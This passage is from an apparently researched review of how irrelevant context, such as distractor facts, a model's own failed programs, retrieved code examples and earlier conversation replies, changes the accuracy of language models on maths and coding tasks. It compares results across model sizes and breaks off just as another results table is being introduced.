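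If false premises cause many of the errors, rewarding only correct answers is an imprecise remedy, because a model can choose the right option for bad reasons. The researchers therefore added a reward for quoting the information that helps to answer the question. With hard distractors, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's average from 24.6 to 31.5, and the extra reward raised it to 33.4. Fine-tuning on sample answers instead lowered the average to 16.7. By contrast, training succeeded in GSM-DC, where the model practised and was tested on the same single type of problem.

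### From borrowed facts to borrowed branches

A model that applies the neighbour's 10 months to Maria makes the same sort of error as one that puts the comparison from `largest` into `count_even`. In both cases, the model copies something irrelevant from the prompt into its answer.

Writing the solution as code did not protect the models from irrelevant facts. Program prompts had the lowest accuracy of the three methods on GSM-IC, though they also had the lowest accuracy before irrelevant facts were added. On the Bengali problems with distractors, Al Nazi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 56.0% and 49.6% on the two sets when it wrote programs, and 64.9% and 63.2% with chain of thought. About 95% of the programs ran, so many ran successfully but gave wrong answers. Marking each quantity as relevant or irrelevant helped somewhat. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to use these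 labels in its solutions solved 65.4% of one set of problems with distractors, against 60.4% for one trained without them.

Gema and colleagues came closest to testing code as a distractor when they inserted irrelevant Python snippets into their counting questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from near-perfect to about 80% as it reasoned for longer, while o3's improved. The task was still to count two objects, not to write a program.

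All these distractors are also facts or fragments placed before or inside the question, and the model has to decide whether they belong to it. A worked example differs because it usually comes with its own question and a finished solution. Shi and colleagues put a solved problem about Elsa's apples in most of their prompts, though it has nothing to do with the question about Maria's soap. On the original problems, Codex scored 95% with the example and a chain-of-thought solution, and 44% with only a request to think step by step.

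## The model's own failed program compared with solutions to other tasks

Coding tools, too, often put finished solutions to other tasks in the prompt, and many show the model a program it has just written that failed its tests. Verma tried both on the same small models. The failed program made the smaller models less likely to succeed, while solutions to other tasks made no measurable difference.

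### Four ways to retry

The models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were the 378 short Python exercises of MBPP+. Each model first wrote one program per task with greedy decoding. If that program failed, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions.

| Condition | What the retry prompt adds to the original task |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling | Nothing |
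| Placebo | The failed program and a notice that it was incorrect |
| Feedback | The failed program and the test output (the failing input, the expected value and the value returned) |
| Reflection | The same as feedback, plus an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting |

Evaluations of self-repair usually compare it with a single attempt, which makes any kind of retry look useful. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts, even if it learns nothing from its failures. In Verma's experiment, retrying with real test output raised the 1.5B model's score by 12.2 points over its first attempts, while blind resampling raised it by 18.3. Every condition allowed the same number of retries, so blind resampling measures how much of the gain comes from trying again.

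Blind resampling needs some randomness, because under greedy decoding a model given the same prompt writes the same program again. Verma therefore sampled all retries at a temperature of 0.8, which lets the model choose less probable tokens. In *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model operated simulated office tools with greedy decoding. When the software deleted each failed call before the next attempt, 80% of the model's failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure, compared with 31% when the failed calls stayed in the transcript.

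### The cost of showing the failed program

The table gives Verma's results. Apart from the first-attempt column, the scores are pass@1 with up to eight retries allowed.

| Model | First attempt only | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

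Showing the failed program with a bare notice lowered the solve rate by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 at 3B, and both losses were statistically significant. At 7B the loss was just under two points, too small to distinguish from chance. These figures understate the effect on retried tasks because they also include tasks solved at the first attempt, which were never retried. The 1.5B model initially failed 164 tasks, then solved about 69 of them by blind resampling but only about 46 with its failed program in the prompt.

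The loss also appeared in a second family of models, DeepSeek-Coder, which lost 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 at 6.7B. In general, models with better first attempts lost less. The 1.5B Qwen model lost slightly more (7.9 points) when Verma repeated the test with uncompressed weights, so its loss in the main runs, which used compressed weights, probably wasn't caused by compression making it worse at handling a longer prompt.

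*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found the same pattern on harder problems. It tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 task-model pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed the visible tests. With four more attempts per pair, the models solved 26 of the 290 through blind resampling but only 8 when shown the failed code, even though the prompt asked for a "corrected, different solution". Adding that instruction without the code made no clear difference, so the instruction alone probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the prompts with code were much longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the code's content from that of its length.

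*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) reports a much larger gap for programs that control a simulated robot arm. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B recovered from 68.3% of 252 initial failures within five retries when it started afresh, but from only 21.4% when the prompt showed the failed program and asked for an edit. The editing prompt even included written guidance on the failure. But asking for an edit also implies keeping much of the old program, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to unwanted copying.

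### Near-identical programs

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the prompt showed the previous program, 33–68% of retries produced a near-identical one, compared with 2–14% under blind resampling. Average similarity between consecutive attempts rose by 0.30 to 0.38 on a 0-to-1 scale.

A good repair may change only one character in a long function and would also score above 0.95, so high similarity alone is not evidence of harm. Combined with the lower pass rates, it suggests that many of these programs were small edits to an approach that needed replacing. The 7B model also stayed close to its earlier programs, but this did little harm, probably because its failed programs were closer to being right.

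Written reflection weakened the anchor. Compared with feedback alone, it lowered the similarity by 0.11, 0.04 and 0.12 at the three sizes, and near-identical programs became about a third less common. At 1.5B, the model solved as many tasks with reflection as with the placebo, but wrote 5.5 times as many output tokens as under blind resampling. At 7B, reflection had the highest score in the table, but its lead of 0.8 points over blind resampling was not significant, and it used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

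### Why the test output added so little

The difference between feedback (real test output) and placebo (a notice that says only "incorrect") was 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three model sizes. None of these differences was significant, although real test output should be more useful.

Gumaan measured the two influences separately in models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The method compares the log-probability that the model will write the failed text again in three situations:

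1. before the attempt appears in the prompt
2. after the attempt appears with a neutral acknowledgement
3. after the attempt appears with the real error message

The change from 1 to 2 measures the effect of the text itself, and the change from 2 to 3 measures the effect of the error message. In a program-repair test with SmolLM2-360M, including the failed program in the prompt raised that program's log-probability by 71 nats, summed over all its tokens, and adding the Python error message lowered it by only 0.7. The net rise was about one nat per token, which makes each token nearly three times as likely on average.

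In Gumaan's tool-calling test, shorter or more detailed error messages hardly changed how often models repeated a failed call, and neither did telling them not to. When the message quoted the failed call, which put a second copy in the prompt, repetition became slightly more likely. Python error messages also often quote the faulty line.

Test results can help, though. In one of İşcan's conditions, the prompt contained the failed code and up to six tests it had failed, written as inputs and outputs. This solved 26 of the 290 cases, compared with 11 when generic advice in the same layout replaced the test results. That contradicts Verma's finding, but the advantage reversed in a small separate sample. The difference in tasks may also matter, since İşcan used only tasks that eight earlier attempts had failed to solve. Even with the test results, the prompt did no better than blind resampling,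 which also solved 26.

### Solved examples from other tasks

To test whether small models simply do worse when a prompt contains more code, Verma put two solved examples before each task. The examples were the same model's earlier correct solutions to other tasks, chosen either at random or by BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The examples never included the task's own solution, and fewer than 2% of the retrieved programs closely resembled the task's reference solution.

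| Model | No examples | Two random examples | Two retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 72.8% | 69.6% |

None of the nine pairwise differences was significant, and their direction was not consistent. Verma concludes that any effect is at most 3.5 points either way. This is good evidence that not all irrelevant code badly damages a small model's work.

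This test is weaker evidence that solutions to other tasks have no effect. At 1.5B, both kinds of example lowered the score by 2.4 points, or about nine tasks, and a true loss of 3.5 points would be more than half the loss from the failed program. The two losses aren't quite comparable either. The scores without examples are identical to the first-attempt scores, so the test apparently allowed one attempt per task, while the failed program could influence up to eight.

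The test also measured only whether the programs worked, so it would have missed harmless leaks such as the counter called `best`. Even a check for copied names might have found little, because the same model had written the examples and would probably have chosen similar names without them.

Verma's examples were also correct and complete, so a model that imitates them too closely still writes a real function. In Jones and Steinhardt's experiment, Codex imitated stubs and produced almost no working programs. Verma's null result therefore doesn't contradict their result.

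Finally, the prompt already stated the required output format, so Verma's examples gave the model less new information than the one in Zhong and Wang's test. It is therefore less likely that a benefit offset a harm of similar size. With a vaguer prompt, the same two examples might have raised the scores.

### Same author or same task

The model wrote both the failed program, which did harm, and the examples that did not. Only the failed program was a wrong answer to the task the model was trying to solve. Verma concludes that the harm is specific to a model reading its own output, but this does not explain why the other examples were harmless.

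Two other studies suggest that a wrong answer in the prompt does harm no matter who wrote it. Gumaan made the failed programs by changing one detail in correct reference solutions, so the tested models had not written them, but the models still tended strongly to repeat them. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions and asked them to check each draft before solving the problem. The drafts came from the three strongest open models on each task, so most models received drafts written by another model. On a test of code reasoning, one wrong draft lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67% to 40%.

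Cheng and colleagues also examined what the models took from the drafts, using the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another measures how different two solutions are. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, even when the models were told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy it.

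The failed program is therefore related to the task but wrong, like the function in Jones and Steinhardt's anchoring experiment. A model can reuse most of it and still seem to be answering the request.

### Earlier replies in a conversation

A chatbot's prompt normally includes all its earlier replies, which may contain mistakes or code for a request that has since changed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those replies help. Four models (Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answered the later messages in 350 real conversations with different amounts of history. GPT-5 compared each answer with one written from the full history, and its quality judgments matched a human rater's in 74 of 80 cases.

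| History kept in the prompt | Models whose answers were about as good as with the full history, or better |
|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 |
| User messages only | 1 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 |

The main gain was a shorter prompt. Summaries or the last exchange often preserved quality with about an eighth of the text, and summaries also made the answers about 25% shorter. Leaving out the replies usually reduced quality somewhat. The loss was modest partly because 36.4% of the later messages were new requests that needed no history.

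These conversations contained replies logged from other chatbots. Huang and colleagues also tested each model with and without its own earlier replies. The 8B model and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them. Models also lost accuracy when school arithmetic problems arrived one fact at a time, and leaving out their replies recovered some of it. In one such problem, GPT-5.2 had to add the tea drunk by 4 students, the tea drunk by 16 more and the tea left over. It correctly answered 12 gallons without its earlier replies in the prompt, but omitted the first group and answered 10.5 when they were included.

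Several of the coding examples show leakage in large models. GPT-5.2 wrote code for an Android chart with import paths that don't exist. When the user corrected it and supplied the right function names, the model adopted the names but kept the invented paths. In another conversation, the user asked to plot data with t-SNE instead of UMAP, and GPT-5.2 kept a distance setting chosen for UMAP. It made neither mistake without the earlier replies.

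A conversation with GPT-4 resembles the failed retries in Verma's experiment. The user's program was supposed to keep a population of 10 individuals, but after the model's first repair it kept 2. It kept 8 after the second repair and 2 again after the third, because the model repeatedly rearranged the same two quantities without checking the function that used them. The user then asked for a summary to paste into a new conversation.

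Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for this kind of harmful carry-over and flagged 14.3% of them. Huang and colleagues took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the new answers showed the problem. Some of the problems might have disappeared if the model had simply answered again, but probably not all 96. For the 30 cases of copied code, the replacement text was random Python code. As with Verma's solved examples, unrelated code did no visible harm, although the check did not count harmless copying, such as a borrowed variable name.

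## What models take from worked code examples

Developers put solved examples in a prompt expecting the model to reuse something from them. Verma found that two solutions to other tasks made no measurable difference to small models, but didn't examine which parts of an example a model uses when it does benefit. Li and colleagues studied this by varying the source of the examples and then their contents.

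### Examples for puzzles and for real projects

The first of their two benchmarks has 362 questions from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, which the models had to answer in both Python and Java. Each question describes everything the program needs to do. For the other benchmark, DevEval, the models had to write 1,427 Python functions from real software projects. These functions often have to call other code in the same project, which the task description doesn't include.

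For each task, a search system added five examples to the prompt, placing the most similar one closest to the task. The LeetCode examples were other questions with their correct solutions, and the DevEval examples were functions and classes from the project. The system ranked candidates by shared words (BM25), by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or, for LeetCode only, by type of algorithm. It never returned the task's own solution. A control condition used five random examples.

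The table gives pass@1 with greedy decoding, and the LeetCode results are for Python. Only Qwen2.5-7B is clearly a small model. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite has 16 billion parameters but uses about 2.4 billion per token, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | LeetCode: no examples | LeetCode: random | LeetCode: similar | DevEval: no examples | DevEval: random | DevEval: similar |
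|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4% | 32.0% | 31.2–37.0% | 11.4% | 12.8% | 18.6–24.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 30.9% | 27.1% | 26.8–28.2% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 20.1–26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3% | 53.6% | 52.5–56.6% | 15.2% | 16.8% | 26.7–36.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 38.4% | 39.8–41.4% | 14.9% | 16.2% | 25.2–37.9% |

On DevEval, the best search method more than doubled every model's score. On LeetCode, solutions to similar questions did not reliably help, even when they used the same type of algorithm. The models seem to have learned little from the logic of those solutions.

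On LeetCode, Li and colleagues tested the statistical significance of improvements but not of losses. In both languages, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite scored lower with every kind of example than with none. Random examples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's Python score by 6.4 points, or about 23 questions. This drop is larger than Verma's upper limit of 3.5 points for any effect, but the LeetCode prompts contained more examples and the questions were harder.

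Copying from the examples probably doesn't explain these losses. Li and colleagues used CodeBLEU to test whether the models' programs were more similar to the retrieved solutions when the models had seen them than when they had no examples. The p-values were at least 0.99 in every configuration, which suggests that the programs were, if anything, less similar after the models had seen the solutions. However, CodeBLEU scores the whole program, so it could miss a single leaked name.

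### What code from the same project supplies

In one DevEval task, a method had to return a text identifier for an object. Without examples, Qwen2.5-32B joined two values with a colon. The search then found a unit test (a short program that checks a function's output), which showed that the identifier should begin with `urn:xmpp:caps#` and its last part should be encoded. With this test in the prompt, the model wrote a correct method.

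In another task, Qwen2.5-32B had to write a method that checks whether a contact on a chat network supports commands. Without examples, it called a class that didn't exist. The search found a neighbouring method that requests information about one particular command. Given this example, the model reused the line that fetches the network client and most of the line that sends the request, dropped the argument naming the command, and added its own check of the reply. The same kind of reuse broke Codex's `common` function, but here the new method needed the borrowed lines.

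To test whether such details accounted for the benefit, Li and colleagues added them to the weaker BM25 prompts, supplying one unit test and a list of the variable, function and class attribute names used in the correct solution. On 586 tasks that had at least one other test for scoring, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 16.0% to 20.5%, close to the 21.0% it reached with better-chosen examples from one of the embedding searches. On LeetCode, a similar list of names gave no reliable benefit, since those programs can use almost any names.

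The models also sometimes copied a function from the retrieved project code as if it were the answer, when it had the same name as the one requested. Li and colleagues observed this in a sample of failures and did not report how often it happened. Telling the models which module each retrieved function came from improved their scores. With the best search method, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 24.7% to 27.8%.

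### Removing names, formatting and implementation details

Li and colleagues then edited the examples. Some edits left a program's behaviour unchanged, such as replacing names with `function0` or `var0`, or exchanging `for` and `while` loops. Another removed the indentation, which kept all the visible symbols but meant Python could no longer run the code. Other edits put the whole program on one line, turned it into a list of tokens, or described its operations in English.

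On LeetCode, the example for this test was the correct solution to the question the model had to answer. The results therefore show how much the models rely on names when they use a helpful example, not how much a distractor leaks into their output. The table gives pass@1 for Python.

| Change to the correct solution | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
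| None | 86.5% | 63.5% | 98.6% | 78.5% |
| Function names replaced | 82.9% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| Variable names replaced | 63.0% | 41.4% | 93.1% | 61.9% |
| Both kinds of name replaced | 55.5% | 42.5% | 89.2% | 58.3% |
| Indentation removed | 84.0% | 64.1% | 94.5% | 77.6% |
| Line breaks removed | 81.5% | 73.2% | 93.9% | 72.1% |
| List of tokens | 71.3% | 79.0% | 87.0% | 67.1% |
| Operations in English | 72.9% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 79.0% |
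| Loops exchanged | 85.1% | 59.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% |
| No example | 38.4% | 30.9% | 55.3% | 39.8% |

Replacing both the descriptive variable names and the function names lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30.9 points. The paper's abstract attributes a drop of up to 30 points to removing descriptive variable names, but replacing variable names alone lowered the score by 23.5 points in Python and 26.5 in Java. With both kinds of name replaced, Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly two-thirds of the benefit of seeing the solution, while Qwen2.5-32B lost about a fifth.

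Formatting usually mattered much less. Removing indentation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.5 points in Python and by less than one in Java. The list of tokens did more harm, but it raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's score by 15.5 points, and Li and colleagues have no firm explanation for the increase. Implementation details sometimes mattered a lot too. In Java, expressing the operations in English lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 28.5 points, slightly more than replacing the variable names did.

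These losses are surprising because a model could have solved every question by copying the programs with new variable names, which still passed all the tests. The prompt may have discouraged copying, since its standard wording introduced the example as the solution to another question with a similar algorithm. The models seem to have rewritten the solution according to their interpretation of it.

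One of GPT-4o-mini's errors fits this explanation. The task was to find the strongest team in a tournament from a grid where each team's row has a 1 for every team it beats. Given a correct solution with numbered variables, the model restored sensible names such as `grid` and `n`, but it returned the first team whose row added up to 0, meaning a team that beats nobody.

For DevEval, Li and colleagues tested a setup closer to ordinary use by editing retrieved project code instead of the correct solution. Replacing both kinds of name lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 24.7% to 17.7% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's from 26.7% to 16.3%. The three formatting edits lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 1.8 to 3.9 points.

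### Misleading names

Misleading variable names can lower a model's score more than meaningless ones. Li and colleagues replaced variable names with ones that are common in other programs but don't describe what the variables hold. On LeetCode in Java, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's score fell to 37.9% with these names, compared with 48.3% with meaningless numbered names. Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same with both kinds of name, but combining three common names into one lowered its Java score from 63.5% to 56.6%.

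DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite scored 12.9% on DevEval with no examples and 26.7% with code examples that kept their original variable names. When the variables in the same examples had misleading names, its score fell to 10.4%, lower than with no examples.

Li and colleagues conclude that models need names with a clear meaning. This fits the LeetCode results, where short descriptive names chosen by another model worked about as well as the originals for Qwen2.5-7B. But on DevEval, all four models did worse with such names than with `var0` and `var1`. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.5% with descriptive names and 20.3% with numbered ones.

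This may be because `var0` is obviously a placeholder, whereas a sensible new name looks like part of the project. A model that used the new name in its own code could refer to a parameter that doesn't exist. This would be harmful leakage, but Li and colleagues didn't check whether the replacement names appeared in the output.

### Three examples that lowered Java scores

Even correct, unedited examples can make code worse. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested four models on 230 Java and 230 Python tasks from the CoderEval benchmark. The prompts contained no examples, the same three general examples for every task, or three retrieved examples whose descriptions were similar to the task's.

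They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. The minimal version only told the model that it was a skilled code generator and should write an executable method. Four longer versions added rules, beginning with one to follow the specified function signature (its name, inputs and type of result). The table shows Java pass@1 from one greedy attempt, first with the minimal prompt and then with whichever version worked best.

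| Model | No examples | Three fixed examples | Three retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.6%, 35.7% | 29.6%, 35.2% | 26.1%, 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.6%, 36.5% | 13.0%, 28.7% | 12.2%, 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6%, 42.2% | 14.4%, 29.6% | 26.1%, 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.4%, 42.6% | 7.0%, 29.6% | 17.8%, 36.1% |

With the minimal prompt, GPT-OSS-20B solved 39.57% of the Java tasks without examples and 14.35% with fixed examples. Its best result without examples was 42.17%. Retrieved examples recovered most of the loss, but only with a more detailed system prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did slightly worse with retrieved examples than with fixed ones. In Python, adding either kind of example changed the minimal-prompt scores by less than two points.

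Cheng and Mastropaolo didn't trace what the models copied. The signature rule didn't change Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score when the prompt had no examples, but it raised the score by 10.0 points with fixed examples and by 12.6 with retrieved ones. So some of the failed programs probably had the wrong name, inputs or types, which the model could have taken from the examples. Such errors are serious in Java because a mismatched type can stop a whole program from compiling.

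GPT-OSS-20B could still solve nearly as many Java tasks with the examples as without them, but it needed more attempts. With some randomness in sampling, one attempt with fixed examples and the minimal prompt succeeded on 18.3% of the tasks, compared with 37.8% without examples. With five attempts, the scores were 45.7% and 48.7%. The examples mainly made wrong programs more likely, as the irrelevant sentences in Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems made wrong answers more likely. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B recovered much less, reaching 22.2% with the examples and 42.6% without them after five attempts.

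### A correct program with a misplaced loop

*FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026), a benchmark of mathematical programming tasks, compared programs that the large model Qwen3-235B wrote with and without examples. The examples were input-output pairs, so the model had no example code to copy.

One task was to compute the conjugate of a partition. A partition is a list of positive whole numbers in decreasing order, such as [3, 1]. If each number is drawn as a row of squares, the conjugate gives the heights of the columns, here [2, 1, 1]. With no examples, the model wrote this program, which passed every test:

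```python
def solve(obj):
    if not obj:
        return []
    result = []
    max_len = obj[0]
    for i in range(max_len):
        count = 0
        for part in obj:
            if part > i:
                count += 1
        result.append(count)
    return result
```

With five examples in the prompt, it wrote this one, shown here with a comment that marks the extra loop:

```python
def solve(obj):
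    if not obj:
        return []
    max_len = obj[0]
    result = [0] * max_len
    for i in range(max_len):
        # Extra loop: takes zeros off the end of the list
        while len(result) > 0 and result[-1] == 0:
            result.pop()
        for part in obj:
            if part > i:
                result[i] += 1
            else:
                break
    return result
```

The correct program counts the parts larger than `i` and appends the count to an empty list. The faulty one starts with a list of zeros to be increased in place, but the added `while` loop removes every zero before any counting begins. For [3, 1], the program crashes because the list has no first element to increase. It passed one of 1,739 hidden tests (0.06%), presumably the empty partition, which it handles before reaching the loops.

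Dan attributes the failure to both the `while` loop and the `break`, and argues that the examples led the model to abandon an algorithm it had learned. The code suggests that the examples had a smaller effect. The model still counted the right quantities but put the step that removes zeros in the wrong place. Deleting that step's two lines would make the program correct, and the `break` is harmless because the parts are in decreasing order. The output doesn't show why the examples had this effect.

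On two other tasks, the share of hidden tests passed fell similarly, from 100% to 1.1% and 12.7%. Across 199 tasks, it fell from 63.1% without examples to 49.1% with five. That drop overstates how common the problem was, because some tasks have far more tests than others. The share of tasks solved perfectly rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. Examples helped most when the answer was a single whole number.

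### Errors after adding retrieved code

*Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (Seddik, Seddik et al., 2026) examined how programs fail when the prompt contains retrieved code. The study tested five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. When BM25 supplied whole question-and-answer pairs, every model did worse on both sets than with no retrieved text. Average pass@1 fell from 49.0% to 34.8% on HumanEval and from 45.4% to 35.2% on MBPP.

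The averages rose to 55.0% and 48.2% when Seddik and colleagues retrieved smaller pieces of code. They split 115,000 Python functions into blocks, such as a single loop or condition, and retrieved the block most similar to each request. This retrieval was more selective, but it also added much less text (about 87 tokens on average on HumanEval, compared with 226 for BM25), so either difference could explain the gain.

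Training can also make retrieved code more useful. In *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three older code models on prompts that included code found by BM25. All three models then wrote programs closer to the reference solutions, although a program can be close to the reference and still not work.

The next table shows how the errors on MBPP changed when Seddik and colleagues added a retrieved block to the prompt.

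| Error | StarCoder2-7B | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 198 → 147 | 180 → 162 | 135 → 146 |
| Undefined name | 51 → 64 | 138 → 65 | 64 → 78 |
| Type mismatch | 11 → 8 | 28 → 37 | 4 → 16 |
| All errors | 265 → 244 | 357 → 269 | 208 → 249 |

Undefined names became more common in two models and much rarer in CodeLlama-7B. Copying a block is likely to produce undefined names, because a loop taken out of its function may use variables that the missing lines defined. Type mismatches could arise if a model kept code written for a different kind of input. StarCoder2-7B also wrote 18 programs with faulty indentation, up from none, perhaps because it copied blocks without re-indenting them. These explanations are plausible, but the counts don't show what caused any particular error.

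Retrieved blocks tended to help with geometry, sorting and searching, where many programs share a common pattern. They hurt results in string processing and data structures. Seddik and colleagues suggest that whether such programs work depends on small details, so a nearly matching example can lead the model away from the exact request.

They advise developers not to add retrieved code to every request. A system could estimate how relevant the code is, check whether it conflicts with the request, and leave it out when the evidence is weak. They did not test such a filter. They generated programs from prompts with and without retrieved text, discarded those that failed to run, and chose the one most similar to the request. Average pass@1 rose to 59.8% on HumanEval and 60.6% on MBPP. Some of that gain may come from having several programs to choose from.

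## Whether small models are more affected

The claim that small models leak more could mean that they copy from irrelevant examples more often, or that they lose more accuracy when they do. Even if one of these is true, size may not be the cause, because small models are usually less capable, and an equally weak large model might do just as badly. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than programming.

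### How often models of different sizes copy

Kukreja and colleagues measured contextual entrainment in two model families, Cerebras-GPT (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). The table shows how much each kind of context raised the logit of the distracting token.

| Context | Cerebras-GPT 111M | Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | Cerebras-GPT 13B | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B |
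|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to the query | 9.69 | 2.46 | 2.30 | 4.85 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Related fact | 7.06 | 4.54 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 4.21 | 3.69 |
| Unrelated fact | 3.02 | 4.67 | 4.61 | 2.09 | 2.59 | 2.72 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.76 | 1.97 | 1.68 | 2.25 | 2.78 |

False and related statements had less effect on larger models, while unrelated facts and random words had more. Kukreja and colleagues describe the effect E as a power of the number of parameters N:

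E(N) = a × N^b

For Cerebras-GPT, b is −0.33 for wrong answers and +0.22 for random words. Doubling the number of parameters therefore weakens the effect of a wrong answer by about 20% and strengthens the effect of a random word by about 16%. The curve is only approximate, since the effects of wrong answers and unrelated facts hardly changed between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters.

If a variable name from an unrelated function affects models the way a random word does, small models should be slightly less prone to entrainment by it than large ones. Jones and Steinhardt's results are consistent with this: Codex copied the stub somewhat more often than CodeGen, which is about half its size. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, though, because it compares only two models, and they come from different companies.

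For whole sentences, by contrast, smaller models were mostly more affected. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* compares 20 models from four families. When the prompt contained an opinion, the log-probability of repeating it rose by 3.91 nats per token in Qwen3-0.6B and 3.35 in Qwen3-32B. That makes each token about 50 times as likely in the small model and 28 times in the large one. The effect of true statements about a different subject also shrank as models grew, which agrees with the "related fact" row above. False statements became slightly more likely to be repeated in larger models, which contradicts the first row.

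Apart from the repeated sentence, the output of larger models was more affected, though a count of copied lines would not show this. For a sentence that was not in the prompt and did not answer the question, the same opinion raised the log-probability by about 0.4 to 0.6 nats per token in the smallest models and by 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest.

### Copying the nearest example, by family

In the made-up-word task, some models copy the nearest example and others apply the definitions. Within most model families, size makes a large difference to which they do. Yang and colleagues say the division "is not a size effect", because Pythia-12B copies and Qwen3-1.7B does not, and this is true when comparing across families. The table gives P(copy), the preference for the copied form over the correct one, with each model's size in brackets.

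| Family | P(copy), from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.91 (410M), 0.75 (1.4B), 0.73 (2.8B), 0.83 (6.9B), 0.80 (12B) |
| OLMo-2 | 0.58 (1B), 0.21 (7B), 0.16 (13B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 (0.5B), 0.49 (1.5B), 0.10 (3B), 0.02 (7B) |
| Qwen3 | 0.50 (0.6B), 0.09 (1.7B), 0.01 (4B), 0.00 (8B) |

In the two Qwen families, the preference for copying weakens mostly as models grow to 3 billion parameters, but in Pythia it is still strong at 12 billion. The Pythia models had much less training than the others, so extra parameters may help only with enough training. The smallest models copy more in this test, but the size at which copying fades differs between families.

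Studies of looser kinds of leakage disagree about whether smaller models leak more. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) introduced the term semantic leakage for output that reflects the meaning of unrelated words in the prompt, as when a person's favourite colour influences the job the model gives them. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones leaked less, although some medium-sized models leaked more than larger ones.

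*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) reports the opposite for Llama base models, whose semantic leakage rate fell with size from 0.83 to 0.69 on one set of prompts and from 0.75 to 0.65 on another. Leakage of irrelevant emotional wording also fell as models grew. The two studies used different model families and prompts, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Studies also disagree on whether instruction training increases leakage. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* found more leakage in instruction-trained models, while *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* found 8% less emotional leakage in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.2-3B than in its base version.

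### What copying costs

A model can be more affected by a distractor and still be less likely to make a mistake. In the Cerebras-GPT family, unrelated facts raised the distracting token's logit more in the largest model than in the smallest. But the largest model also started with a much larger gap between the correct token's logit and the distracting token's. With the unrelated fact in the prompt, the gap was 3.33 at 111 million parameters and 5.96 at 13 billion, which made the correct token roughly 28 and 390 times as likely as the distracting one.

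Verma makes a similar argument about failed programs. All three Qwen models stayed about equally close to their own failed programs, but staying close works better for a stronger model because its failed program is better.

The next table gives the loss compared with blind resampling. The last column, calculated from Verma's figures, divides this loss by the share of tasks that the model failed on the first attempt, because only those tasks were retried.

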